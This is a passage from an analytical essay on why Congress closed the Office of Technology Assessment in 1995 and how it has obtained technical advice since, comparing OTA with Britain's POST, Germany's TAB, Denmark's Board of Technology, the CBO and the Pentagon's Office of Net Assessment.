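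But Bereuter voted to save the Office of Technology Assessment, as did Henry Hyde, one of the best-known conservatives in the House. Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the subcommittee on military research and was a leading supporter of missile defence, also defended the office. The week before, his subcommittee had added $800 million for missile defence, and he told the House that much of the evidence for the increase had come from the office's studies, including one on the spread of missiles around the world.

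The timing also counts against a grudge as the motive. Republicans controlled the Senate when Ashton Carter's 1984 paper angered them, and could have tried to cut the office's funding then. Instead, Congress raised the office's staff cap for 1985. Most of the Republicans who arrived in 1995 had not been in Congress for any of these disputes. According to The New Atlantis, the new members were practically unaware that the office existed, so they are unlikely to have held a grudge against it.

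Nobody in the June debate attacked the office over missile defence, but this is weak evidence that the issue didn't matter, because Republicans may have preferred not to mention it. The old quarrels probably mattered most to senior members and long-serving staff. They knew the office well enough to defend it to newcomers, and some of them may have chosen not to.

### Gingrich and the middleman

Gingrich instead argued that members of Congress should talk to scientists themselves. The New Atlantis traces the claim that the office was an unnecessary middleman back to him, and quotes a spokesman who asked in 2004, "Why would you put a filter between you and a scientist?"

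Gingrich did talk to scientists, so this was not just an excuse. It also fits the bill's only funding increase, which was for digitizing the Library of Congress's collections so that people could consult them directly. Packard described the project as part of a "cyber" Congress, a phrase he credited to the Speaker. Fazio thought it absurd for a cyber Congress to begin by closing the agency that helped it separate fact from fiction on technical subjects.

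But the committee left the CRS's budget unchanged, even though a general objection to middlemen should have counted against the CRS too, since its whole job is to read what experts write and explain it to legislators.

The idea also works better for Gingrich than for most of his colleagues. Houghton told the House that only three of its members were scientists. A legislator who telephones one expert may not know that others disagree, or how to tell who is right. The New Atlantis compares the office to a journalist, a translator and a fact-checker, all middlemen who can be useful.

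The spokesman made this remark nine years after the closure, so it is weak evidence of what Gingrich thought in 1995. Packard gave better evidence that Gingrich wanted the office gone when he cited Gingrich's opposition before the vote on 22 June and asked members to "support the Speaker". Gingrich was also responsible for filling the empty board seats.

### A small agency that few members used

The title of a 2026 Federation of American Scientists essay, *Demand is the Hard Part*, suggests another explanation. The office had worked mainly for committee chairmen. If members protect the agencies they use, that would help explain why the CRS and the Congressional Budget Office kept their funding. The CRS should have been the safest, because it answered about half a million questions a year from all over Congress. Congress also needed the Congressional Budget Office's estimates to pass and enforce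 budget laws.

In the House vote of 22 June, 31 Republicans, about one in seven of those who voted, supported keeping the office's work going. They included seven of the 19 Republicans who chaired standing committees, but only three of the 73 who were first elected in 1994. These counts come from matching the names in the Congressional Record to members' positions.

| House Republicans | Number in group | Voted for the amendment |
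| --- | --- | --- |
| Chairmen of standing committees | 19 | 7 |
| First elected in 1994 | 73 | 3 |

This is what we would expect if support came from people who had used the office. It is not proof, because the new members were also more conservative on average and more loyal to Gingrich, who had helped many of them win. The difference is large, although the chairmen are a small group and Walker was among those who voted no.

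Another vote on 21 June suggests the same. Shortly before the House debated the OTA, Michael Castle, a Delaware Republican, proposed cutting $4.6 million, a little over 1 percent, from the $360 million that the bill provided for members' own staff, offices and mail. Packard opposed the cut, arguing that members had already "given at the office", and the committee had indeed already reduced these accounts below what members were entitled to spend. The House rejected Castle's proposal by 215 to 213. But all members relied on these accounts, whereas few had ever ordered a technology assessment.

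The office may have had so few defenders partly because its influence was hard to see. Weldon, who defended it, said it affected Congress "in ways that none of us really are aware of or understand". Kennedy and James Walsh, a New York Republican, both credited it with saving $368 million on the Social Security computers, but this did not help the office's budget because the money stayed in another agency's accounts. The office's own cost appeared every year in the small budget that Congress was trying to cut.

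Low demand explains why the office was vulnerable, but not why Republicans wanted to abolish it instead of cutting its budget by 15 percent. The best explanation for that is symbolism, which Bimber stressed in a 1998 study of the closure. A 15 percent cut would have saved about $3 million, and nobody outside Washington would have noticed. Closing the office let Republicans announce that they had sacrificed a whole agency, and it caused them less trouble than closing any of the others would have.

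The House bill was already $26 million under its limit, more than the office's entire budget, so the House could have funded the office without exceeding the limit. Fazio also pointed out that moving the office into a federal building would save $2 million a year in rent.

Gingrich and Packard's opposition to Houghton's amendment is harder to explain in this way. The amendment would have abolished the office as a separate agency without adding to the cost of the bill, so Republicans could have had their symbol and kept most of the analysts. Packard said he objected to the damage to the Library, and he may well have meant it, but Fazio had offered to repair that damage with money the committee had not used. At least some of the leaders probably objected to the office's work, not just to its being a separate agency.

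The office had some support in Congress, with 220 votes in the House and 45 in the Senate. But most of these members were apparently unwilling to hold up Congress's whole budget to save it. That made the office an obvious thing to trade away in a conference committee, which works in private on hundreds of items at once.

Republicans did not get much credit for closing the office. Bimber, quoted in The New Atlantis, found that the press tended to present the closure either as short-sighted or as the end of another congressional perk, like free ice deliveries and subsidised haircuts.

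## What has Congress relied on since 1995?

Ron Packard's claim in 1995 that other bodies could do the Office of Technology Assessment's work was mostly wrong for more than twenty years. It is more accurate today because GAO has, since 2019, built a science team about as large as the old office.

### The National Academies and the CRS

Congress first turned to the National Academies. In the Congress of 1997 and 1998, it requested or ordered 59 reports from them, compared with a historical average of about 22. By 2001 and 2002, the number had returned to the average. The Congressional Research Service takes these figures from Peter Blair, a former assistant director of the office who later became an executive at the academies, and says it is unclear why demand fell.

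In 2006 Blair, who worked for the academies, told the House Science Committee that time and cost could limit their usefulness to legislators. Their studies took 18 months on average, and a federal agency first had to negotiate a contract and pay for each one, which often added six to nine months. If Congress ordered the study in a law, it had to pass that law first. Blair also said the academies were less well equipped to compare policies when the choice depended on values and the experts might never agree.

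The CRS has the opposite strengths. Any member can ask it a question, and most answers take hours, days or weeks, though a few complex reports take several months. Congress never told it to do technology assessments. In 1999 it moved many of its science analysts into sections on subjects such as energy, health and defence. Blair thinks this badly diluted its coverage of science policy, while CRS managers thought it made its analysis more comprehensive.

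Two former CRS employees have made a more serious complaint. One called the service risk-averse and increasingly politicised. The other said it had moved from nonpartisan advice to neutrality, and that this had weakened its analysis. An analyst who must stay neutral may only report that the parties disagree, even where a nonpartisan analyst could tell one of them that it has its facts wrong. The two former employees' views may not be typical.

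### Advice from people with a stake

In 2019, Newt Gingrich still believed that members of Congress should get advice directly from scientists. He told Cahlink (2019), in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, that any lawmaker could contact any Nobel Prize winner in the country.

Lobbyists, however, approach legislators without being asked. Moran (2026) reports in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357 people, roughly twice the size of GAO's science team. Moran was writing for an advocacy group that wants Congress to rebuild the office, and the count doesn't show how many of these lobbyists explain technology. But those who do can answer the same day, at no charge, and often know the product better than any government analyst.

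Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that outside sources of advice may have agendas they do not disclose, in testimony at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science's *Science and Technology Advice for the U.S. Congress* (2006). A legislator knows who pays a lobbyist and can discount the advice accordingly, but a think tank's paper on chip exports might not mention that a chipmaker had helped pay for it.

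The office also relied on outsiders with a stake in the issue, but its staff put opponents on the same panel and wrote the conclusions themselves. A congressional aide with a dozen think tank papers would have to weigh them alone, probably in an afternoon.

Rush Holt made a similar point at the same hearing. In remarks quoted by The New Atlantis, he said that Congress had plenty of information but could not judge its quality, and that outside groups were slow and often did not know what was going on in Congress.

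The committee's Republican chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, had supported the office but was less sure that better advice would help. According to AIP, he thought Congress often had sound analyses but lacked the political will to act on them. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress one of the most advised bodies in the world and said the problem was the gap between what it receives and what it can absorb. If the report is right, more reports would do little good, but people who could explain the existing ones might help a lot.

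| Source | What it produces | Who may ask | Usual time | Does it recommend? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Technology Assessment (to 1995) | long assessments, shorter papers, briefings | committee chairmen, the board, the director | one to two years for a full assessment | no, it gave options |
| National Academies | reports that a committee of experts agrees on | Congress or a federal agency, with a contract for each study | 18 months, plus six to nine for the contract | usually |
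| CRS | answers, briefings, reports | any member or committee | hours to weeks, sometimes months | no |
| GAO's science team | assessments, two-page explainers, audits, consultations | mostly committees for long studies, any office for advice | about a year for the first assessment | options in assessments, recommendations in audits |
| Think tanks | papers, testimony, model bills | nobody needs to | varies | usually |
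| Company lobbyists | briefings, draft amendments | nobody needs to | often the same day | yes, for their employer |

### GAO's first assessments

GAO took up technology assessment slowly, starting with a trial. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on the trial and to report by June 2002. Three senators asked for a study of technologies for border control. After talking to congressional staff, GAO chose biometrics, which means recognising people automatically from features such as fingerprints, faces or irises. Its analysts followed their usual audit procedures. GAO also contracted the National Academies to convene two meetings, where 35 outside experts advised on the technology and its implications for privacy and civil liberties. GAO published the assessment in November 2002.

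The trial took about a year, faster than most of the old office's full assessments, but Congress did not provide steady funding afterward. In 2003, Senate appropriators wanted $1 million for three more studies, but the final law left the money out. GAO produced an assessment of cybersecurity anyway, in 2004. The Senate committee then said that GAO should take on only assessments that the leaders of both chambers supported, whereas a single committee chairman could request one from the old office.

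In 2007 the Senate committee said it was not creating a separate body because of budget constraints. Congress provided $2.5 million for GAO's technology assessments in 2008. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 technology assessments in 18 years.

Congress gave all these instructions in the reports that accompany its spending bills. As of 2020, it had given GAO some money for technology assessment but had never made the work one of GAO's legal duties. The law establishing the Office of Technology Assessment was still in place, but the office had no funding.

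### The votes to bring the office back

Holt tried to revive the office itself in 2001 with a bill that had 87 cosponsors from both parties but never got a hearing. In July 2004 he instead proposed an extra $30 million for GAO to do the same kind of work. The House rejected his amendment by 115 to 252, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004).

Jack Kingston, a Georgia Republican, was the only member who spoke against it. He listed the National Academies, the 3,273 people at GAO and the 729 at CRS, and said Congress had "not suffered because of the loss of technology assessment". He also said closing the office had saved $274 million. The staff numbers are a weak argument, since GAO had published only two technology assessments by then. Closing the office did save money, but his figure averages about $27 million a year over ten years, more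 than the office ever received in a single year.

In June 2016, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to restart the office with $2.5 million, much less than Holt had sought. It lost by 179 to 223, but the share of members voting yes had risen from 31 to 45 percent since Holt's attempt. Takano failed again in 2017 and 2018. All of these amendments, including Holt's, would have taken money from the Architect of the Capitol, who maintains Congress's buildings. Holt's would also have taken some from the government's printers. In 1995, Amo Houghton had faced the same difficulty of having to take the money from elsewhere.

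Congress came closest to reviving the office in 2019, after Democrats had won back the House. The House passed a spending bill with $6 million to reopen it, about a sixth of its last budget after inflation. A bipartisan House committee on modernising Congress unanimously recommended reviving it. Takano and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced nearly identical bills to rename it the Congressional Office of Technology and correct some of its old weaknesses. Under the bills, any member could have asked for a study, and staff could have given quick advice without waiting for the board.

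Some old opponents had changed their minds. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina who had spoken against the office in the House, told Cahlink that he had been "rather dimwitted on science" at the time. But Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) reports that at a hearing in December 2019 Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, was still citing the Heritage Foundation's 1984 complaints about missile defence.

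The final law, passed in December 2019, left out the $6 million and gave GAO $40 million more, part of it for science staff. The Takano and Tillis bills never got out of committee. Supporters of the idea tried again with a bill in October 2026.

### The 2019 study

Physics Today blames the loss of the $6 million largely on a study that Congress had ordered the year before. Republicans on the spending subcommittee had wanted to wait for the study before deciding anything. The CRS hired a nonprofit, the National Academy of Public Administration, which produced *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019).

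The panel agreed that Congress had a problem. The number of committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings by 63 percent between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015. Staff in members' own offices spent more of their time answering constituents. The panel's advice was to:

- strengthen GAO's science team and adapt its procedures to technology assessment;
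- expand the quick answers and consultations that the CRS gives on science;
- create a small office under a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, who would help committees hire experts and scan for issues on the horizon;
- set up a council to keep these bodies from duplicating each other's work.

The panel never evaluated a revival of the old office, so Physics Today's word "rejected" is a little too strong. The panel's members thought Congress had made clear since 2002 that it wanted GAO to do the work. Michael McCord, a panel member, told the House Science Committee that a revival would not be a terrible idea, but "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that". He doubted that Congress would keep supporting something it had declined so often.

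This is circular as an argument about whether Congress needed the office. Congress had asked the panel what it lacked, and the panel left out one answer because Congress had not already chosen it. McCord's point is much stronger as a prediction, since an agency that half of Congress does not want may not survive the next change of majority. But Congress did revive another agency that it stopped funding in 1995, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises on government procedure. Congress reopened it in 2009 with $1.5 million and was still funding it ten years later.

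McCord said the panel's own choice, GAO, was fundamentally designed to look backward, an objection Charles Mosher had raised in 1972. Schuman and Graves (2019), in *Evaluating the 2019 NAPA Report on S&T Policy Assessment*, also doubted that GAO's culture could adapt to horizon scanning and to questions about values. They asked how the proposed adviser would pick topics and who would oversee the adviser's office. Congress followed the advice to enlarge GAO's team but did not create the adviser's office, which left no office responsible for early warning.

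### A team the size of the old office

GAO set up the team in January 2019 with 49 people and planned to expand it to between 100 and 140 if Congress asked for enough work. It had 129 by July 2022, according to GAO (2022). GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025, of whom about 40 had doctorates. The Office of Technology Assessment had about 190 staff when it closed. All of them worked on technology assessment, whereas GAO's team also audits federal science programs and helps other auditors with engineering questions.

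By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments, about five a year, and 53 two-page explainers. GAO puts its total output since 2019 at almost 150 reports, or roughly 25 a year, compared with the old office's average of about 35 publications a year. By 2020 the American Action Forum, a think tank, had criticised GAO's reports for offering few policy options. GAO now says its assessments include, as standard, options for promoting a technology or regulating its effects.

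GAO issued more than 60 audit reports on AI between 2018 and February 2025, covering both the government's own use of AI and its wider effects on society. A GAO official wrote in The Hill that the agency's team had trained more than 500 congressional staff in overseeing AI. The White House also included GAO's framework for holding agencies accountable for their AI systems in its government-wide guidance. Much of this work is still auditing, and Congress may learn little about what AI systems will be able to do in three years from even an excellent audit of how the Defense Department is reorganising itself to use them.

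GAO has improved on the office in one way, by reaching out to members who hold no committee leadership post. It now assigns them senior officials as "ambassadors". Its science team also gave more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. Graves and Schuman (2019) thought in *Fact Sheet* that the old staff's informal help to congressional aides was at least as important as their reports, and GAO's consultations seem to be replacing some of that help.

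After OTA closed in 1995, Congress had no technology assessments of its own until 2002 and very few until 2019, while the Internet and then social media spread through the country. Nobody can show that Congress would have legislated better with more assessments, and Boehlert would have doubted it.

GAO also has no equivalent of the office's evenly split board. The loss of early-warning work is smaller than it looks, because the office mostly answered requests. But the 2019 panel found that no agency had explicitly taken responsibility for horizon scanning, though GAO had done some.

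### GAO's own troubles

Putting technology assessment inside a large agency looked safer than giving it to a small one. GAO has thousands of employees, members of both parties use its audits, and it survived the 1995 cuts.

But the science team now depends on how GAO's other disputes turn out. GAO also rules on whether the president is spending money as Congress directed. In September 2026 it found that President Trump's plan to cancel $810 million for health, education and other programs broke budget law, as Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports. The White House budget office responds to such findings by saying that GAO has no authority over the administration because it is part of the legislative branch.

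The House Appropriations Committee voted in May 2026 to cut GAO's budget by 25 percent, to roughly $610 million. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reports that the committee's bill would also stop GAO's head from suing over withheld money without specific permission from Congress. The Senate's draft, published in November, has no such restriction and would raise the budget by nearly 6 percent, to $860 million. Congress had not settled the difference by early December. Although the dispute is not about technology assessment, a 25 percent cut would be hard to make without affecting GAO's technology assessment team, which has more than tripled in size since 2019.

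GAO has also had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro finished his 15-year term as Comptroller General at the end of 2025. The president nominates the Comptroller General, but a 1980 law sets up a commission of congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates first. Krawzak (2026) found in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that Republican leaders had skipped this step. Senate committee staff asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon in November and gave them until eight the next morning.

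Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, answered that the parties had simply sent in separate lists the last time. They did, but only after the commission had interviewed some 20 candidates and failed to agree.

Trump chose Eric Ueland as Comptroller General. Ueland was a deputy director of the White House budget office, which disputes GAO's authority. He told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and promised to oversee the administration he had helped to run (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). He may mean it, and a Comptroller General's long term gives some freedom from the president who made the appointment.

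More than a dozen groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates at Public Citizen, had already asked Congress to take the president out of the process altogether, according to Roll Call's *Interest groups say president should not pick next GAO chief* (2026). Jack Brooks's suspicion in 1972 now looks less unfair: he thought a Comptroller General might side with the president.

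The committee approved Ueland on 1 December 2026. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping the nomination out of a planned vote on a batch of nominees. Tillis had introduced the Senate bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment seven years earlier.

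## Why have some public foresight bodies lasted while others were closed?

Like GAO, other public bodies that study the future have met political trouble, with very different results. Britain's and Germany's parliaments set up their own versions of OTA around 1990 and still have them. Denmark's parliament stopped paying for its version in 2012. In Washington, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has outlasted many majorities that disliked its figures. The Pentagon closed its office for long-range strategy in March 2025 and brought back a smaller one by October.

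CBO and the Pentagon's office are useful comparisons because both had to tell powerful people things about the future that those people might not want to hear. Neither did technology assessment, since CBO mainly estimates what bills will cost and the Pentagon's office mainly compared armed forces.

### Britain's office began as a charity

In April 1985 Ian Lloyd, a Conservative MP, suggested in the House of Commons that Parliament should have an office like Congress's OTA. The following March he visited OTA with three colleagues, and they concluded that its principles would work at Westminster. Senior civil servants disagreed. Ledgerwood's 2022 history, *‘Armed with the necessary background of knowledge’*, quotes their warning to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that such an office "would end up by acquiring its own political imperatives".

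Thatcher had trained as a chemist and liked the idea, but she refused to spend public money on it. Michael Clark, one of the MPs who went to see her, said in a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (2000) that she told them to find the money in industry and universities, then took a cheque book out of her handbag and wrote them a cheque for £100.

The founders of the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) set up a charity in 1988. The first promises of yearly support totalled £18,700, including £20 from one MP, £2,000 from the Royal Society, and £5,000 each from the chemical company ICI and the oil company Esso. POST opened in 1989 with three or four researchers, in rooms belonging to one of its member organisations.

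Relying on such donors would have become awkward as soon as POST wrote about oil or chemicals. In 1991 Lloyd asked a Commons committee for parliamentary funding. Most answers to a questionnaire for MPs and peers were favourable to POST, but some members worried that it duplicated the research service of the Commons Library. Ron Packard used much the same argument against OTA four years later. The argument failed in Britain, and Parliament began funding POST in April 1993.

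Even then, Parliament funded POST only for fixed periods. Clark, who chaired its board for several years, won one extension of three years and another of five. When the Commons considered the next review in November 2000, Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members all supported making POST permanent. Peter Lilley, a former Conservative minister, said he knew little about it and asked why it had never evaluated whether global warming was happening. Other members called out that it had, and the Liberal Democrat Richard Allan listed its reports on the subject going back to 1990. In 1995, far fewer people in the US House of Representatives knew OTA's work that well.

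POST's main readers are individual members of either House, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a guide from the European network of such offices. Members, committees, outside organisations and the public can suggest subjects. A board of ten MPs, four peers and four outside scientists or engineers meets quarterly to decide what to study.

Many of POST's reports are only four pages long. Nick Palmer, a Labour MP, told the Commons that he could understand a complex issue from one over a bowl of cornflakes. POST can also report early, as it did on stem cell research in June 2000, five months before a Commons debate on the subject. Clark said POST had recommended more than half of the advisers his science committee used, so it regularly served a committee as well as individual members.

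Clark thought POST had done well by staying small, whereas OTA "got bigger and bigger" until it was too expensive to keep. He was wrong about OTA, whose staff cap had not risen since 1985. Science in Parliament (2013) gives a better explanation, that POST became permanent because demand for its services had grown dramatically. The journal belongs to the parliamentary group that founded POST, so it is likely to favour POST, but the praise in the 2000 debate supports its explanation.

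POST does not seem to have had a dispute like OTA's over missile defence. It came under pressure over money and overlap while it was new and cost very little.

### Germany's office works under contract

The Bundestag, the German parliament, took sixteen years to agree on a design. The Christian Democrats proposed an assessment office in 1973, when they were in opposition, and the other parties later made proposals of their own. TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* describes the three rival designs that were left in 1989:

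- The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted an existing committee to take charge and an outside institute to do the studies.
- The Social Democrats wanted a new committee with a unit of about 15 researchers inside parliament.
- The Greens wanted a foundation, with legislators and outside experts at its head.

The governing parties used their majority to adopt their own design that November. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) opened in August 1990, when a nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe signed a contract for a three-year trial. Although the opposition had lost the vote and could easily have seen TAB as serving the government, the Social Democrats joined the governing parties in the motion that made the service permanent in 1993.

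The service is permanent, but the Karlsruhe institute has needed a new contract every five years to run it, and the parliamentary committee has changed its partner organisations over time. In June 2023 the committee voted unanimously to keep the institute until August 2028, according to India Education Diary's *Karlsruhe Institute of Technology To Support The Bundestag For Another Five Years* (2023).

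*Goodbye Expert-Based Policy Advice?* (Kehl, Albrecht and colleagues, 2021), written by TAB staff, explains that every party group has equal representation on the body that steers TAB. According to EPTA, politicians choose the subjects, but the institute appoints the director after consulting the committee. This makes it hard for a legislator to place an aide on the staff, which was how OTA got into trouble in 1977.

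TAB is less strict than OTA was about avoiding recommendations. Kehl and colleagues analysed 30 of its reports on digital technology and found that TAB had worded many of its "options" as things that should or had to be done. When the reports took a position on values, they mostly relied on existing law or official policy. A report on technology for disabled workers, for example, cited the stated goals of German disability policy. OTA's practice of carefully listing options without recommending any may have helped its reputation, but TAB has lasted more than thirty years without keeping to it.

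### Denmark's board loses its grant

Denmark set up its Board of Technology in 1986 as a temporary body and made it permanent with an act of parliament in June 1995, three months before OTA closed. The board was admired abroad, especially for its consensus conferences, in which ordinary citizens question experts and then write a report together.

In the autumn of 2011, shortly after Denmark changed governments, the plans for the 2012 national budget included closing the board. Ulla Burchardt, who chaired the Bundestag committee in charge of TAB, asked the Danish parliament to reconsider in an open letter, *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology* (Burchardt, 2011). She wrote that many countries looked to Denmark for inspiration, that the board had won an international award the year before, and that even GAO had joined the European network under Danish leadership. These were good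 arguments about the board's quality, but its supporters abroad had no vote on the Danish budget.

The public board had closed by 20 June 2012, when a new foundation took over its work. The foundation funds itself through projects for clients, who at first were mainly local governments, public agencies and European Union bodies. According to EPTA, it expected annual turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) and hoped to add charities and the Danish parliament as clients. It promised rules to prevent clients from influencing the findings of projects they paid for.

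The Danish entry in EPTA's guide attributes the board's closure to "block politics". According to the entry, Danish parties had formed a left and a right bloc over ten years, and because the blocs talked to each other less, they had less use for independent assessments. Requests for parliamentary hearings had also fallen markedly in the previous five years. This account favours the board by blaming politicians, but an organisation is unlikely to invent a fall in demand for one of its main services from its most important customers.

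The board's own choices may have contributed to its closure. It had a duty to inform public debate as well as parliament, and a citizens' conference is less useful to a busy legislator than a four-page note. The closure does not seem to have been retaliation for a report.

### CBO and the $2.4 trillion estimate

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to have its own estimates of what bills would cost. Until then, the executive branch had supplied them. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint CBO's director for four years, and the office is funded by the same yearly bill that used to fund OTA. It has about 275 employees, according to PBS's *What is the CBO?* (2025).

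House Republicans passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill on 22 May 2025. Early that summer, CBO estimated that the bill would reduce revenue by $3.7 trillion and spending by $1.3 trillion over ten years, adding $2.4 trillion to deficits. The estimate was unwelcome to Republicans, who had spent the previous four years criticising Democrats for the national debt.

Their leaders responded by attacking CBO. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, said "We're not buying the CBO's estimates", according to the public radio station WFDD. The president's press secretary called CBO "partisan and political" and pointed to its employees' donations to Democrats, as NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a ‘Partisan’ Institution That Can’t Be Trusted* reports. The donations are fair to mention, but they are not evidence of an error in the estimate.

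Two other criticisms concerned CBO's estimates themselves. The Washington Times (2025) reported that revenue after Trump's 2017 tax cuts had averaged $170 billion more than CBO first projected. CBO's projection was too low, though high inflation after 2021 also raised tax receipts and had little to do with the tax cuts. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, argued that the 2025 bill would reduce deficits by $1.4 trillion. He assumed that the 2017 tax cuts would have continued without the bill. CBO instead compared the bill with existing law, under which most of those cuts would expire at the end of 2025, so both calculations can be right.

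Trump signed the final bill on 4 July. On 21 July, CBO estimated that it would cost $3.4 trillion through 2034, the Associated Press reported (Freking 2025). The attacks had evidently not stopped CBO from publishing an even larger number, but Congress had already passed the bill without silencing the office.

Closing CBO would be much harder than ignoring it, because Congress has built its estimates into the way it handles bills. One House rule requires CBO and the staff of the joint tax committee to estimate, where practicable, how a major bill would affect the economy and how those effects would change the budget. CBO applied this rule to the 2025 bill in a report reprinted by Claremont McKenna College. A majority that abolished CBO would have to rewrite such rules and find someone else to produce the estimates. The obvious candidate is the White House budget office, which the other party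 would control after some future election. The new Republican majority of 1995 faced the same problem, and it left CBO's budget alone.

### A Pentagon office with one client

The Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared American forces with those of rival countries and looked 20 to 30 years ahead. It worked for the secretary of defense, and many of its studies were classified. It had about a dozen staff, and its first director, Andrew Marshall, stayed until 2015.

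The Office of Net Assessment had already faced one threat in about 2013, when the Pentagon planned to put it under a lower-ranking official. Mac Thornberry, a senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, and a handful of colleagues proposed a bill to keep it reporting to the secretary of defense, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Propose Bill to Prevent Pentagon from Moving Office of Net Assessment*.

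On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, who had become defense secretary that January, ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Under his memo, described in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), civilian staff would move to other Pentagon jobs, military staff would return to their services, and the department would cancel the office's contracts. A Pentagon spokesman said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges".

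Saving money cannot have been much of a reason. The office cost $10 million to $20 million a year out of a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion, according to a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). The same memo called for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities, so he seems to have objected more to its work than to having such an office.

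Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had been pressing for the office's closure and had recommended it to Hegseth in January. He complained that the office wasted money on unrelated research and had for years neglected its actual job, the net assessment. The Pentagon's inspector general, who reviewed 20 of the office's contracts, supported part of this complaint. According to Grassley's speech in the Congressional Record (2022), the inspector general found that the office's staff had improperly taken on supervisory duties for all 20 contracts and that the files were incomplete.

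The complaint was partly political from the start. Sen. Chuck Grassley's interest began with payments to Stefan Halper, an academic who had also been an FBI informant and had secretly recorded members of Trump's 2016 campaign. His office's statement, *Grassley Praises President Trump’s Move to Shutter DOD’s Office of Net Assessment*, mentions both the contracts and the recordings. Cleaner paperwork would have given Grassley less to criticize, but he might never have examined it if Halper had not been involved.

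Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the closure "shortsighted", and CNAS (2025), a think tank, published a defence by a former staff member. The defence credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge decades ahead. Secrecy makes that claim difficult for outsiders to check, and it also limited the number of people who could defend the office from their own experience.

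By October 2025 Hegseth had restored the office with less money and a lower rank. The experts Bimber described answered to many people, but this office's staff answered to one, who could close it with a memo and reopen it on his own terms.

### The six bodies compared

| Body | Who governs it | Who pays, and for how long | Who may ask for work | What it supplies, and how fast | Who objected to closure, or would | What happened |
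| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTA | 12 legislators, half from each party | Congress, yearly | committee chairmen, the board, the director | full studies in one to two years | most House Democrats, some senior Republicans | no money since 1995 |
| POST | 14 legislators, 4 outside scientists or engineers | Parliament, for fixed terms until 2001 and permanently since | anyone may suggest, the board decides | four-page notes, often ahead of a debate, and longer reports | members of all the main parties | still open |
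| TAB | a parliamentary committee, with equal representation of party groups | the Bundestag, by five-year contract | committees | mostly long studies, some short overviews | the committee that runs it | contract until August 2028 |
| Danish Board of Technology | its own board, under an act of parliament | the state until 2012, clients since | parliament's committees, and the board itself | hearings and briefing notes, longer public projects | sister offices abroad | a foundation since June 2012 |
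| CBO | a director whom congressional leaders appoint | Congress, yearly | committees, and the rules of Congress require some estimates | estimates while a bill is still moving | committees that need its estimates to pass bills | still open |
| Office of Net Assessment | the defense secretary | the Pentagon, yearly | mainly the secretary | studies looking 20 to 30 years ahead | some senators, former staff, contractors | closed March 2025, back by October with less money |

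In these cases, small size, a founding law and equal treatment of the parties do not explain which bodies lasted. Clark's idea that small bodies are safe does not fit the Office of Net Assessment, which had the smallest staff of the three American bodies. OTA and the Danish board each had its own founding act but still lost their funding, while TAB has lasted on the basis of a passage in the Bundestag's rules of procedure and a contract. OTA treated the parties equally, as TAB does, but was still abolished.

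Unwelcome findings don't explain why some bodies closed and others survived, either. CBO regularly angers the majority and keeps its budget, whereas the Danish board lost its grant without any obvious quarrel over a report.

The surviving bodies have users whose own work would suffer almost immediately without them. This is clearest for CBO, because committees need its numbers to advance their bills. Without POST, an MP would have to research a topic such as stem cells alone or ask a lobbyist. In Denmark, by contrast, legislators had largely stopped asking for hearings, and most members of Congress had never requested anything from OTA.

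TAB fits this pattern less well. It mainly produces long studies for committees, as OTA did. But it belongs to a regular committee that has technology assessment in its name, so closing TAB would take away part of that committee's own job. OTA's board, by contrast, handled no legislation and had nothing to bargain with. The German contract may also help. The researchers work for an institute in Karlsruhe, so ending TAB would abolish no agency, and a politician who wanted to be seen cutting government would gain little.

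Both European survivors also went through regular reviews. A review brings a body's supporters together on a known date, usually when nobody is in a hurry to cut a budget, and lets critics ask for changes short of closure. One successful review is clearly not enough, since the Danish board passed a similar review in 1995 and still closed seventeen years later. If parliament had needed to renew the board every five years, it might have noticed the fall in demand sooner, but it might equally have closed sooner.

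All three closures came within a year of a change of power. Republicans took over Congress in January 1995, Denmark got a new government in October 2011, and Hegseth became defense secretary in January 2025. Newcomers have rarely used the body themselves, and they have promises to keep. But CBO, POST and TAB have all survived several such changes, so a change of power puts these bodies at risk but is not enough on its own to close one.

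### How much six cases can show

Six bodies are too few to establish why some lasted and others were closed, because there are nearly as many plausible explanations as bodies. They are still enough to refute a simple rule, such as "a founding law keeps an agency safe".

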